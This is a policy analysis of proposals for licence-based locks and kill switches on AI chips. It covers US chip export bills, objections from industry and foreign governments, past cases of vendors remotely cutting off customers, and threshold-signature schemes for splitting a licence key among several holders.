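With a national regulator, the decision would rest with officials who answer to a legislature and courts. Owners would send the regulator their chips' identity numbers, perhaps with details of their purpose and location, and could use email for machines without a connection. But owners of exported chips would depend on a regulator that answers to another country. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI firms to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous. That power would apply to the firms and their models, not to chips. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would make the decision to shut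 down a model.

A group of states could share the decision. Ansari describes proposals under which a licence would need approval from all or most of a defined set of governments, so the power to sign would be split among them. The case for this is strongest when rivals limit each other's AI development. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that there may be no single body that every party trusts to look deeply into its AI programme. CNAS notes that a small number of allied countries cover the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only a few governments would have to agree to build the mechanism in. However, hospitals and companies in other countries would also depend on the licences.

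Petrie's calculations assume a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day. Whoever signs the licences would have to issue 2 billion a day, or about 23,000 every second. The firmware design would need fewer than two a second for a million chips on weekly licences. No official could review each block's request, so a computer would approve them by default, and people would decide only which chips to exclude. The signing key would also have to be in constant use, so it could not be kept locked in a vault until an emergency.

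Petrie suggests that future blocks might accept licences for particular model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or for approved kinds of work. The authority would then choose which AI models a customer could run, as well as whether they could use the chip. CNAS says that governments need not use such features as soon as they are installed. But a chip with Petrie's blocks can't compute at all without a licence, so a government that wanted to leave the power unused would have to keep approving everyone, and it could stop doing so at any time without touching the chips.

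### What the design costs

Exchanging nonces is a problem for isolated data centres, whose owners keep them off outside networks to protect secrets. Petrie estimates that the nonces amount to about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data per chip. At 16 bytes per nonce, this fits a chip with roughly 1,000 blocks, while one with 10,000 would send 160 kilobytes. Even at 10 kilobytes per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would send a gigabyte for every round of licences. Because the nonces are random, a guard checking the outgoing files couldn't distinguish them from encrypted secrets. The firmware design is easier to check, since owners only need to send a list of identity numbers that doesn't change.

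Flaws in the blocks could also stop legitimate work. Petrie says chip designers can manage this risk as they do for the other components they combine on a chip. That seems reasonable for ordinary design errors, but with so many blocks, each one must be very reliable. If one block in a million failed, and each chip had 10,000, about 1% of chips would have a faulty block, which could stop them working unless the designers included spares. A firmware update could not repair a mistake in the circuit itself.

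Even a working off-switch halts any harmless work on the same chip. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose slowing chips by restricting their access to on-chip memory. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, the strongest of these controls reduced performance on AI tasks by about 80%. The researchers assume that either a detector on the chip or a signed message from a trusted authority would trigger the slowdown. A reliable detector would require a better understanding of what AI models are doing, and an owner could block a message as easily as an "off" command. Slowing a chip when its licence lapses would avoid the problem of blocked messages, as RAND's proposal does.

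The slowest part is replacing chips that have no blocks. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and Petrie acknowledges that it takes even longer to displace the old. Leading chip designers would have to cooperate, and thousands of extra blocks could complicate their layouts even though they take up little space. According to Ansari, CNAS expected sufficiently widespread deployment to take four years after 18 months to four years of development. If work began in January 2027, the locks would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Until then, any owner who wanted to avoid the licences could keep running older chips. In Ansari's pessimistic case, the leverage that chips provide could erode by about 2032.

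## What US law and pending bills let the government decide

No US law requires AI chips to carry such locks, and the main chip bills before Congress would not either. US officials control chips earlier, when they leave the country, by granting or refusing export licences. An export licence permits a company to ship a product to a particular buyer. Unlike an operating licence, it has no technical effect on the chip, which runs equally well whether it was sold legally or illegally.

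### Discretion under existing law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute behind these licences. A December 2026 Reuters article carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes the Commerce Department's authority to block or allow advanced chip exports as broad and requiring no congressional input. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) notes that licence applicants have no presumption of approval.

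The department can also change its policy quickly. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. By 11 May, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The total included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

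### The Chip Security Act as introduced

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (S.1705) in the Senate on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House bill of the same name (H.R.3447) a week later, with seven co-sponsors from both parties. The Senate bill covers chips and computers in certain export-control categories, chiefly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for the computers that contain them.

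Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require location verification on every covered product before its export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The Secretary would choose the technique, which would have to be feasible on the day the bill became law. Anyone holding an export licence or similar authorisation would have to report promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or had gone to the wrong user, or that someone had tried to tamper with it.

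The bill would also let the Secretary check a chip's ownership and location by any method the Secretary considers appropriate, and keep a record of each chip's location and user. That record could become the central registry that location checks need.

The bill's more far-reaching powers are in its provisions on later study. Within a year, the Secretary of Commerce would have to assess, together with the Secretary of Defense, whether chips needed further mechanisms. The assessment would have to cover "workload verification methods" (ways to check what kind of computing a chip is doing) and methods "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Slowing or disabling a smuggled chip would be such a modification. If the Secretary of Commerce judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, the department would have to require them on exported chips within two years, without another vote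 in Congress. A bill about location could therefore have led to an off-switch by regulation. The Senate text contained no clause about kill switches.

### The House rewrite and the kill-switch clause

A U.S. House discussion draft from August 2025, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), included such a clause. Huizenga kept it in a fuller version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered as an addition to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Under the clause, nothing in the text directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only inside an approved area.

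The clause on kill switches only stops anyone from reading the act as an order to require one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, overstates this when it claims that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause does not stop the Secretary from trying to require one under another power, and a neighbouring clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement authority under the 2018 act. Whether the 2018 act would support such a demand is a separate legal question. A chip maker could also add a kill switch voluntarily.

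The June 2026 text differs from the original Senate bill in several other ways.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What a mechanism must establish | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern" |
| Accepted methods | Location verification | Site audits, attestations by approved firms, timed replies, or others the Secretary accepts |
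| Reports of suspected diversion | Mandatory | The Secretary may require them |
| Later mechanisms | The Secretary must require those judged appropriate | The Secretary may require them |
| Waiver | None | On grounds of competitiveness and national security, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo and any others the Secretary names. Attestation here means a company's formal statement that it can account for all its chips, not a message signed by a chip. The company would normally be headquartered in the United States, or be a subsidiary of a company that is, and would have to keep continuous control of the hardware.

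The Secretary could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. The amendment requires Commerce to act only to the extent consistent with recommendations the Secretary would already have sent to Congress, so a Secretary who favoured light measures could recommend them and then be required to do little more. The list of subjects for study no longer includes workload verification or changes to the functions of smuggled chips, but the Secretary could still examine "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use.

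An audit can work in a data centre with no outside connection, but Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which might give a dishonest operator time to move hardware before inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and it is strengthened by prosecutors' allegation that smugglers filled an audited site with replica servers. Commerce could require surprise visits, but the amendment would not oblige it to.

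The committee's March 2026 text, which Rehman quotes, made reports mandatory, but the June version made them optional. Both versions allow a reasonable time for repairs, then trigger the reporting rule if a mechanism still can't confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The House wording is potentially broader than the Senate bill because a chip's failure to respond could lead to a report, whereas under the Senate bill an exporter who had heard nothing from a chip might have had no credible information to report.

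Rehman also worries about the timetable. If the act became law in December 2026, the first requirement could take effect as late as December 2027. Commerce would then have until December 2028 to assess improvements and up to two more years to require them, though it could move faster.

### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae, an Argentine news outlet citing MIT Technology Review. Technology trade groups have also argued that location checks should be validated at global scale before they are mandated, that isolated data centres could not comply, and that tracking would make American chips less competitive.

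In reply, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to the H100 prototype and to Nvidia's statement that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". It argues that a requirement to prove the technology at global scale before deploying it at that scale is impossible to meet. It says isolated sites could use audits or company attestations instead. On competitiveness, it repeats the common argument that reliable tracking would make region-wide restrictions unnecessary.

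Much of the industry's argument about feasibility has weakened since March. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him the company could comply, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia has since made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign cloud firms. But this does not prove that the checks would withstand a determined smuggler, and audits in isolated data centres would not give the continuous assurance that timed replies offer.

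The argument about competitiveness is harder to settle because it depends on what Commerce does with the results. The June amendment calls for the Secretary to recommend looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms, but doesn't require any loosening. Nvidia also questions the need for the bill. In October 2026 it called the known diversion of controlled products insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, though that comparison leaves out any undetected diversion.

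### The route through the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May that administering it would take the equivalent of ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. With so few staff, Commerce would have to rely heavily on companies to do the checking.

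Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. By July the Senate's main package of amendments to the defence bill included the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks's office. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put them in the final version of the defence bill, which still had to pass. The reporter Maggie Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations, wrote that the two bills had changed very little.

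Negotiators had not released the final text at the time of Eastland's report, so nobody outside the negotiations could confirm that the kill-switch clause was still in it. It probably was, since it appeared in the House drafts of August 2025 and June 2026 and the late changes were reportedly small. However, the final wording matters because the clause as written in those drafts was not a real prohibition.

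### Congressional review and remote access

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over individual export licences. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, the administration would have to notify Congress before approving a sale of advanced AI chips to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela under Maduro. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, compares this to the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976.

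The President can veto a joint resolution, so opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the President wanted. The review would reveal proposed sales and delay them for a month, but it would block few that a President was determined to allow.

An outright ban would be a stronger limit. The original bill would have ended existing licences and imposed a temporary blanket denial until the administration submitted a new national security strategy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. Eastland describes the December version as a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips, one generation beyond the H200, to China and other countries of concern. Lau and colleagues describe a revised text with a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. The text is not final, and lawmakers circulated several versions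 in November, which may explain the difference.

The Commerce Department extended its own controls on 16 November 2026, when it issued its interim rule on remote access to rented chips in data centres outside China. Eastland calls the rule a first step towards keeping Chinese firms away from clusters large enough to train advanced models. The following day, according to The Standard, Commerce said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

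The executive branch wrote the remote-access rule that limits Chinese customers, and it could relax that rule, as it relaxed its policy on sales to China in January. Putting the restriction in a statute would make it harder to relax. The AI Overwatch Act includes provisions on remote access, and a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce explicit authority over it.

### Foster's plan for operating licences

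The Chip Security Act would help officials learn that a chip had reached China but would give them no means of stopping it. According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. His party won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, which improves the bill's prospects, but he has published no text and the President could veto it.

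Foster's bill would move the law from requiring reports to requiring permission. Its effect would depend on what "connecting" means. If a chip checked its licence only when it joined a network, an owner could keep using it offline. If it could not compute at all without a licence, as in Petrie's design, disconnecting it would not get around the check. Congress would also have to decide who issues licences, how long they last, on what grounds the issuer may refuse one, and whether the rule covers chips inside the United States, which the Chip Security Act's June text exempts.

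A later Congress could require licences in a new law without repealing the kill-switch clause, which governs only how officials and judges read the Chip Security Act. The clause would still make the change of direction obvious, because supporters of location checks have been assuring buyers that nobody wants an off-switch.

### Who holds each kind of control now

Chip designers and manufacturers still control the hardware. The June amendment would not direct Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to a chip, and it exempts factories that only make chips for others. The makers also keep control of firmware, because the bill would not give the government a signing key.

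AI chips still have no licence authority, and Foster's bill would create the role.

Control over data may change first. Nvidia already receives information through Fleet Intelligence, and the Chip Security Act would let Commerce demand the information it needs to record each exported chip's location and user. The bill's June text would let Commerce seek that information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips.

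Commerce makes the rules under the President's direction. The pending bills would give Congress more of that power through the ban on sales and the 30-day review. The review applies only to sales to listed adversaries, so it would not protect a buyer in France or Singapore if Commerce refused a licence or tightened the rules on chips already installed. The buyer's government could protest but would have no vote in the decision.

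## Why buyers and other governments object to a single controller

The Chinese government objected before US law required any such mechanism. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a device or control it.

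The Trump administration had blocked H20 sales in April and lifted the block about two weeks before the summons. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the regulator's notice in English. The notice cited US lawmakers who wanted tracking features on exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It described no test of an H20. The regulator may have been thinking of reports like the one from CNAS, which argued in 2024 that chip makers already sold many of the parts an off-switch would need. Selling those parts does not mean that chip makers had built a working off-switch.

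A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely fine at no more than 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much worse. In 2023 the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one within two months, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from it. Other Chinese companies became cautious too.

### Nvidia's answer

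Nvidia immediately denied that anyone could control its chips remotely. In early August its chief security officer, David Reber, gave a longer answer in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which the company published in English and Chinese. He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The words "do not" answered Beijing, and "should not" was aimed at the American lawmakers whose proposals had alarmed Beijing.

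Nobody has published evidence against the denial, but it applies only to the chips as they are now. Nvidia could still sign an update that disables them, although the owner would have to install it.

Reber argued that a kill switch would give hackers a single point to attack and would destroy trust in American technology. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving. He also listed places where Nvidia's GPUs are used, including MRI machines, air-traffic radar and game consoles, but much of that list is irrelevant because the main proposals concern data-centre chips. His objection to secret backdoors also doesn't apply to CNAS's plan, which rejected secrecy. The parking-brake comparison still applies, because knowing about the remote control doesn't help the buyer drive once the dealer has set the brake.

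Reber did accept software that customers choose to run, such as monitoring tools. Nvidia retreated from that standard in November 2026, when it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

### What happened to sales

Chinese authorities had already spent several weeks sending companies notices that discouraged H20 purchases, with the strongest warnings about government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (12 August 2025). Later that month Nvidia's finance chief said H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter (Fortune, 2025). Actual sales were about $50 million, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm.

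The backdoor allegation can't explain all of that gap. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia prepares for exponential growth in AI inference*. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese commentators were suspicious even before the summons, because American officials had publicly described the H20 as outdated and said that selling it would hold back Huawei. Beijing also wanted its own chip industry to grow, so a security complaint was useful whether or not Chinese officials believed it.

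The dispute did not end the trade. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H200) in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia then stopped the shipments without giving a reason. Chinese companies evidently still wanted the chips when both governments allowed the sales, even though a US firm signed the firmware.

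### Fear of a shutdown ordered from Washington

The 2024 proposals from CNAS and RAND drew a similar objection within the United States. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, Castro argued that users at home and abroad would fear that the US government could shut down their computing on its own authority. Castro pointed out that American officials raise the same fear about other countries, as when the Biden administration warned that China might remotely disable cars on American roads or cranes in American ports. Officials who find that risk intolerable can hardly expect France or India to accept it from the United States.

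American policy on the H20 gives some support to this fear. The US government banned sales of the chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. The ban affected only new sales, so Chinese companies could keep using the H20s they had. If the chips had needed operating licences, the same officials could also have blocked renewals, and any licence lasting only days would have expired during the three-month ban.

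A government could also charge for permission. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) describes how the Trump administration required H200s going from Taiwan to China to pass through the United States so that it could collect a 25% tariff. It can collect that tariff once per chip, whereas a licence authority could demand a payment at every renewal, and the customer would have more to lose by refusing because the chips would already be installed.

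### Cut-offs that have already happened

Vendors have remotely disabled products and services in other industries, though the details are often disputed.

In spring 2022 Russian forces took tractors and combine harvesters from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city. CNN reported that they moved some of the machines to Chechnya, more than 1,000 km away, but couldn't start the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. CNN relied largely on an unnamed local businessman, who also believed the thieves were looking for specialists to bypass the lock. It is unclear whether the dealer or the manufacturer sent the command. Few people would object to locking out thieves, but the same lock could also stop a farmer from using the machine.

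The dispute at the International Criminal Court is closer to what foreign governments fear. In February 2025 the US government sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected but said it had never suspended services to the court itself. It is still disputed who made the decision and whether Microsoft would have cut off the account if the court had refused to cooperate. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative.

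In July 2025 Microsoft also suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data and to software it had paid for, although neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The case shows that a vendor may cut off a customer out of caution, without an order from its own government.

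Nayara could ask an Indian court for help because Microsoft does business in India. A foreign licence authority with no office or assets there would be much harder to sue.

### Buyers who go elsewhere

Castro also argued that on-chip controls would raise costs without adding value for customers, making American chips less competitive. Castro already expected export restrictions to reduce the revenue American firms could spend on research, and thought on-chip controls would weaken them further. CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit even without better products, because buyers may see them as politically neutral. It compares this with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of its cost and partly because they worry about American control through its software. That worry has affected purchasing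 decisions even though nobody has confirmed that Washington has ever disabled an ally's F-35.

This argument is weaker for AI chips in the short run. A European designer would probably still depend on TSMC and ASML, and if the governments in that supply chain agreed on a mechanism, buyers would have little choice outside China. Huawei and other Chinese makers are the main alternative, and their growth began without any licence requirement. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese makers reached 41%. These are second-hand estimates, but if they are roughly right, the export bans and Beijing's industrial policy caused most of Nvidia's loss. How much a licence requirement would add to it is unknown.

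Many Chinese companies have also kept using foreign data centres despite the political risk. They lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Private firms seem willing to depend on others for computing power when they need it badly enough. Governments may be less willing, and in China the government can decide for companies.

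The more serious problem is that the buyers with the most reason to leave are the ones the mechanism is meant to restrain. A state that plans to break a limit on AI training has a strong reason to build or buy chips without a lock, even if they are slower, while a hospital in Lyon whose software runs on Nvidia chips has little reason to replace them. Nvidia's sales could therefore stay strong even after the mechanism had stopped restraining such states.

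### A target for attackers

According to CSIS, critics worry that chips that contact an outside server give attackers a new route for spying or sabotage. The risk depends on the design. An attacker who took over the server used for a basic location check would learn little unless the firmware handling the messages had a flaw. TRT World reports that security specialists think engineers can build such checks without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data.

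Off-switches carry more risk. If a chip obeyed an "off" command, anyone who stole the signing key could send one. If it stopped by default when its licence expired, an attacker wouldn't need the key and could keep the licence authority's servers offline until the current licences ran out, which would take up to a week with weekly licences. In Petrie's design, which resets a chip's allowance when it loses power, a power cut during the server outage would stop the chips at once, and they would stay off until the servers recovered.

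Software updates already create a similar weakness. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, forcing airlines to cancel flights and hospitals to cancel appointments. Nvidia's update system presumably carries some risk of this kind today, but a customer can often test an update before installing it, while delaying a licence renewal would not be safe.

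### Use against opponents at home

A government could also use licences against its own citizens. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) supports using chips as a tool of regulation but warns that poorly designed controls could centralise power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that advanced AI could do much of the work of those soldiers and officials. Whoever controlled the licences could add to this danger by keeping their own AI running while stopping everyone else's.

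A president who wanted to silence a newspaper that used AI to analyse leaked documents would need police officers, and usually a judge, to confiscate its computers. Refusing a licence might take only one entry on a list of excluded chips. But if the newspaper rented its chips from a cloud company, the refusal would also affect other customers using the same hardware, which would make the abuse hard to hide. Petrie suggests later adding licences for particular AI models, which would remove that obstacle by letting the authority block only the model the newspaper used.

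Courts could limit abuse of the licensing power, but licences may expire before courts rule. If a newspaper's licence has three days left when it appeals and the appeal takes three weeks, it loses its computing for 18 days even if it wins. Lawmakers could require the authority to keep renewing licences until a judge has ruled, but a smuggler could then file an appeal and finish training a model while the case is pending.

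The pending US bills would not create this power, since they concern exported chips. But a licence system covering only foreign users would confirm their suspicions, and one covering everyone would expose Americans to the same risk.

### What supporters reply

Supporters of location checks answer that reporting is different from disabling. According to CSIS, they say the checks would not change a chip's performance or collect users' data, and would only produce signals for investigators to follow up. This is a good answer to the claim that a location check is a kill switch, but someone could still add one later, and the clause on kill switches in the House text would not prevent that.

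A second reply is that buyers already depend on their vendors. They need Nvidia for security fixes, spare parts and the next generation of chips, so a hostile American government could hurt them badly without any new mechanism. That is true, and it matters most to companies at the frontier of AI, which must keep buying new chips to stay there. But an ordinary chip keeps working after its vendor stops supporting it, so its owner has months or years to find another supplier, whereas the owner of a licensed chip has until the licence runs out.

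Supporters can also point out that an export ban is a cruder use of the same power. A ban on a whole country punishes honest buyers along with smugglers, while location checks or licences would let Washington allow sales to the honest ones. Buyers in Malaysia or Thailand, which now face American restrictions on advanced chips, may well be better off with a monitored chip than with none. Buyers in countries that can already import freely, such as France, would gain nothing, because they face no ban.

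## Splitting a licence key among several holders

Buyers such as a French hospital would have less to fear from operating licences if no single government could block a renewal. Cryptographers can arrange this by splitting the signing key among several holders, so that it works only when enough of them take part.

### Sharing a secret

Suppose the key is the number 5. A dealer, the person who sets up the scheme, picks a second number at random, say 3, and uses the two numbers to define a line:

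*y* = 5 + 3*x*

The arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The dealer gives each holder the value of the line at a different point. Holder 1 gets the value at *x* = 1, which is 8. Holder 2 gets the value at *x* = 2, where 5 + 6 = 11 leaves 0. Holder 3 gets the value at *x* = 3, where 5 + 9 = 14 leaves 3. The secret is the value at *x* = 0, which the dealer gives to nobody.

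Any two holders can recover the line, because two points determine it. Holders 1 and 2 have the values 8 and 0, a change of −8 in one step. This equals 3 modulo 11, so one step back from 8 gives 8 − 3 = 5. Holders 2 and 3 have 0 and 3, a rise of 3 in one step, so two steps back from 0 gives −6, which equals 5 modulo 11. Holders 1 and 3 have 8 and 3, a change of −5 over two steps. This equals 6 modulo 11, or 3 per step, so one step back from 8 again gives 5.

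A single holder learns nothing about the secret. Holder 1 knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 8 modulo 11. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8, and if the secret were 1, the slope would be 7. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes are equally likely because the dealer chose the slope at random. This secrecy depends on using remainders. In ordinary arithmetic, holder 2's share would be 11, the secret plus twice the slope. Twice any whole number is even, so holder 2 would know that the secret was odd.

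Real schemes replace 11 with a prime number of about 76 digits, so nobody can find the key by trying every possibility. To require three holders instead of two, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a threshold of *t* needs a curve whose highest power of *x* is *t* − 1. To add more holders, the dealer hands out more points on the same curve.

Secret sharing protects a key in storage but not in use. To sign a licence, somebody has to collect enough shares to rebuild the key, and that person could keep a copy. The dealer, who splits the key into shares, has also seen the whole key.

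### Signing without assembling the key

With a threshold signature, the holders sign together and the whole key never exists in one place. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, also known as RFC 9591, specify one such method. It produces a Schnorr signature, a standard type whose main part is a simple sum:

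*z* = *r* + *c* × *s*

Here *s* is the signing key and *r* is a secret random number that the signer uses only once. *c* is computed from the message, the public key and a public value derived from *r*. The signature consists of *z* and that public value.

The sum is easy to split among the holders because the key is a weighted sum of the shares. For holders 1 and 3 in the example, the weights are 7 and 5, and 7 × 8 + 5 × 3 = 71, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. The weights depend only on which holders take part, so they need not be secret.

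Suppose *c* is 4. Holder 1 picks the random number 6 and computes 6 + 4 × 7 × 8 = 230, which is 10 modulo 11. Holder 3 picks 9 and computes 9 + 4 × 5 × 3 = 69, which is 3 modulo 11. They send only the 10 and the 3, which add up to 13, or 2 modulo 11. Someone who held the whole key and used 6 + 9 = 15 as the random number would have computed 15 + 4 × 5 = 35, which is also 2 modulo 11. Holder 3 learns nothing about holder 1's share from seeing the 10, because the random number hides the share.

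FROST does this in two rounds. In the first, each holder publishes a commitment, a value that fixes its random choices without revealing them. The holders need one another's commitments to calculate *c*. In the second, each holder computes its part of the signature and sends it to a coordinator, who adds the parts together. Each holder also uses two random numbers instead of one, and FROST ties them to the message and the group of signers, which prevents a forgery attack that worked on earlier designs.

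The result looks like an ordinary signature. A chip needs only one public key to check it, and can't tell which holders took part.

The simpler alternative is for each holder to sign the licence with a separate key. The chip stores all the public keys, checks each signature and counts the valid ones. This method needs no joint setup, lets each holder choose a different type of signature, and shows who approved. But a chip with Petrie's security blocks, the small licence-checking circuits spread across it, would have to do several checks in each block instead of one. The factory would also build every holder's public key into the chip, so replacing a holder would mean replacing the chips. With a threshold key, the holders can issue new shares of the same key to a changed group without changing the chips. However, if enough former holders kept their old shares, they could still sign together.

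FROST produces Schnorr signatures, but the blocks in Petrie's main design check ECDSA signatures, so FROST would not work with them. Threshold methods for ECDSA exist but are more complicated. Chip makers have not yet built these blocks into AI chips, so it may be easier to design blocks that check Schnorr signatures instead.

How the key is set up matters more when the holders are governments that distrust one another. Connolly and colleagues give instructions for setup by a trusted dealer, who knows the whole key. They mention joint key generation as the alternative but don't specify a method. In a typical version, each holder draws a random line and gives every holder, including itself, a point on it. Each holder then adds up the points it has received. The sums lie on a new line whose value at zero is the key, which nobody has ever known. Rival states would presumably insist on a method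 like this.

FROST also needs every holder chosen for a signature to finish both rounds. A holder who sends a false part or stops responding can make the attempt fail. The coordinator can detect a false part mathematically but needs another way to detect a holder who has stopped responding. In either case, it must start again with a replacement, which delays the signature. If no other holder is willing, nobody can sign.

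### How many can approve and how many can block

If a licence key is split among *n* holders so that any *t* of them can authorise a licence, then any *n* − *t* + 1 of them can block one by refusing to sign, because only *t* − 1 holders are left.

| Rule | Holders needed to authorise | Holders who can block | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 1 | One party decides everything |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | Work continues if one holder is absent |
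| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | Every holder has a veto |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | Work continues if two holders are absent |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | Approval is hard and blocking is easier |

The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so for a given number of holders, making approval harder makes blocking easier.

Chips that need an operating licence stop when it isn't renewed, so if renewal takes *t* of *n* holders, any *n* − *t* + 1 of them can shut the chips down by withholding their signatures. If chips instead stopped only on receiving a signed order, *t* holders would have to sign it. A 3-of-3 rule is very good at preventing a secret licence for one holder's friends, but it also lets any one of the three holders shut down the chips.

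The right threshold depends on which abuse people fear more. Governments worried that a rival will secretly approve its own forbidden training runs should want a high threshold, while a hospital that only wants its chips to keep running should want a low one. Under a 1-of-3 rule, all three holders would have to refuse before the hospital's chips stopped, but any one of them could license a smuggler.

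### What designers have proposed

Petrie recommends a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to use the authorisation keys, so that a thief who broke into one party's systems could not produce unlimited licences. Petrie also mentions requiring several independent bodies to agree before chips can run, but leaves the details to future work. A quorum designed to prevent theft could consist of separate offices that all follow the same government's orders, but protecting buyers from that government would require key holders who can refuse its orders.

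In Petrie's design, a million chips would need roughly 23,000 licences a second. If the holders used threshold signing, every participating holder would have to contribute to each licence, so each holder would need its own computer signing automatically.

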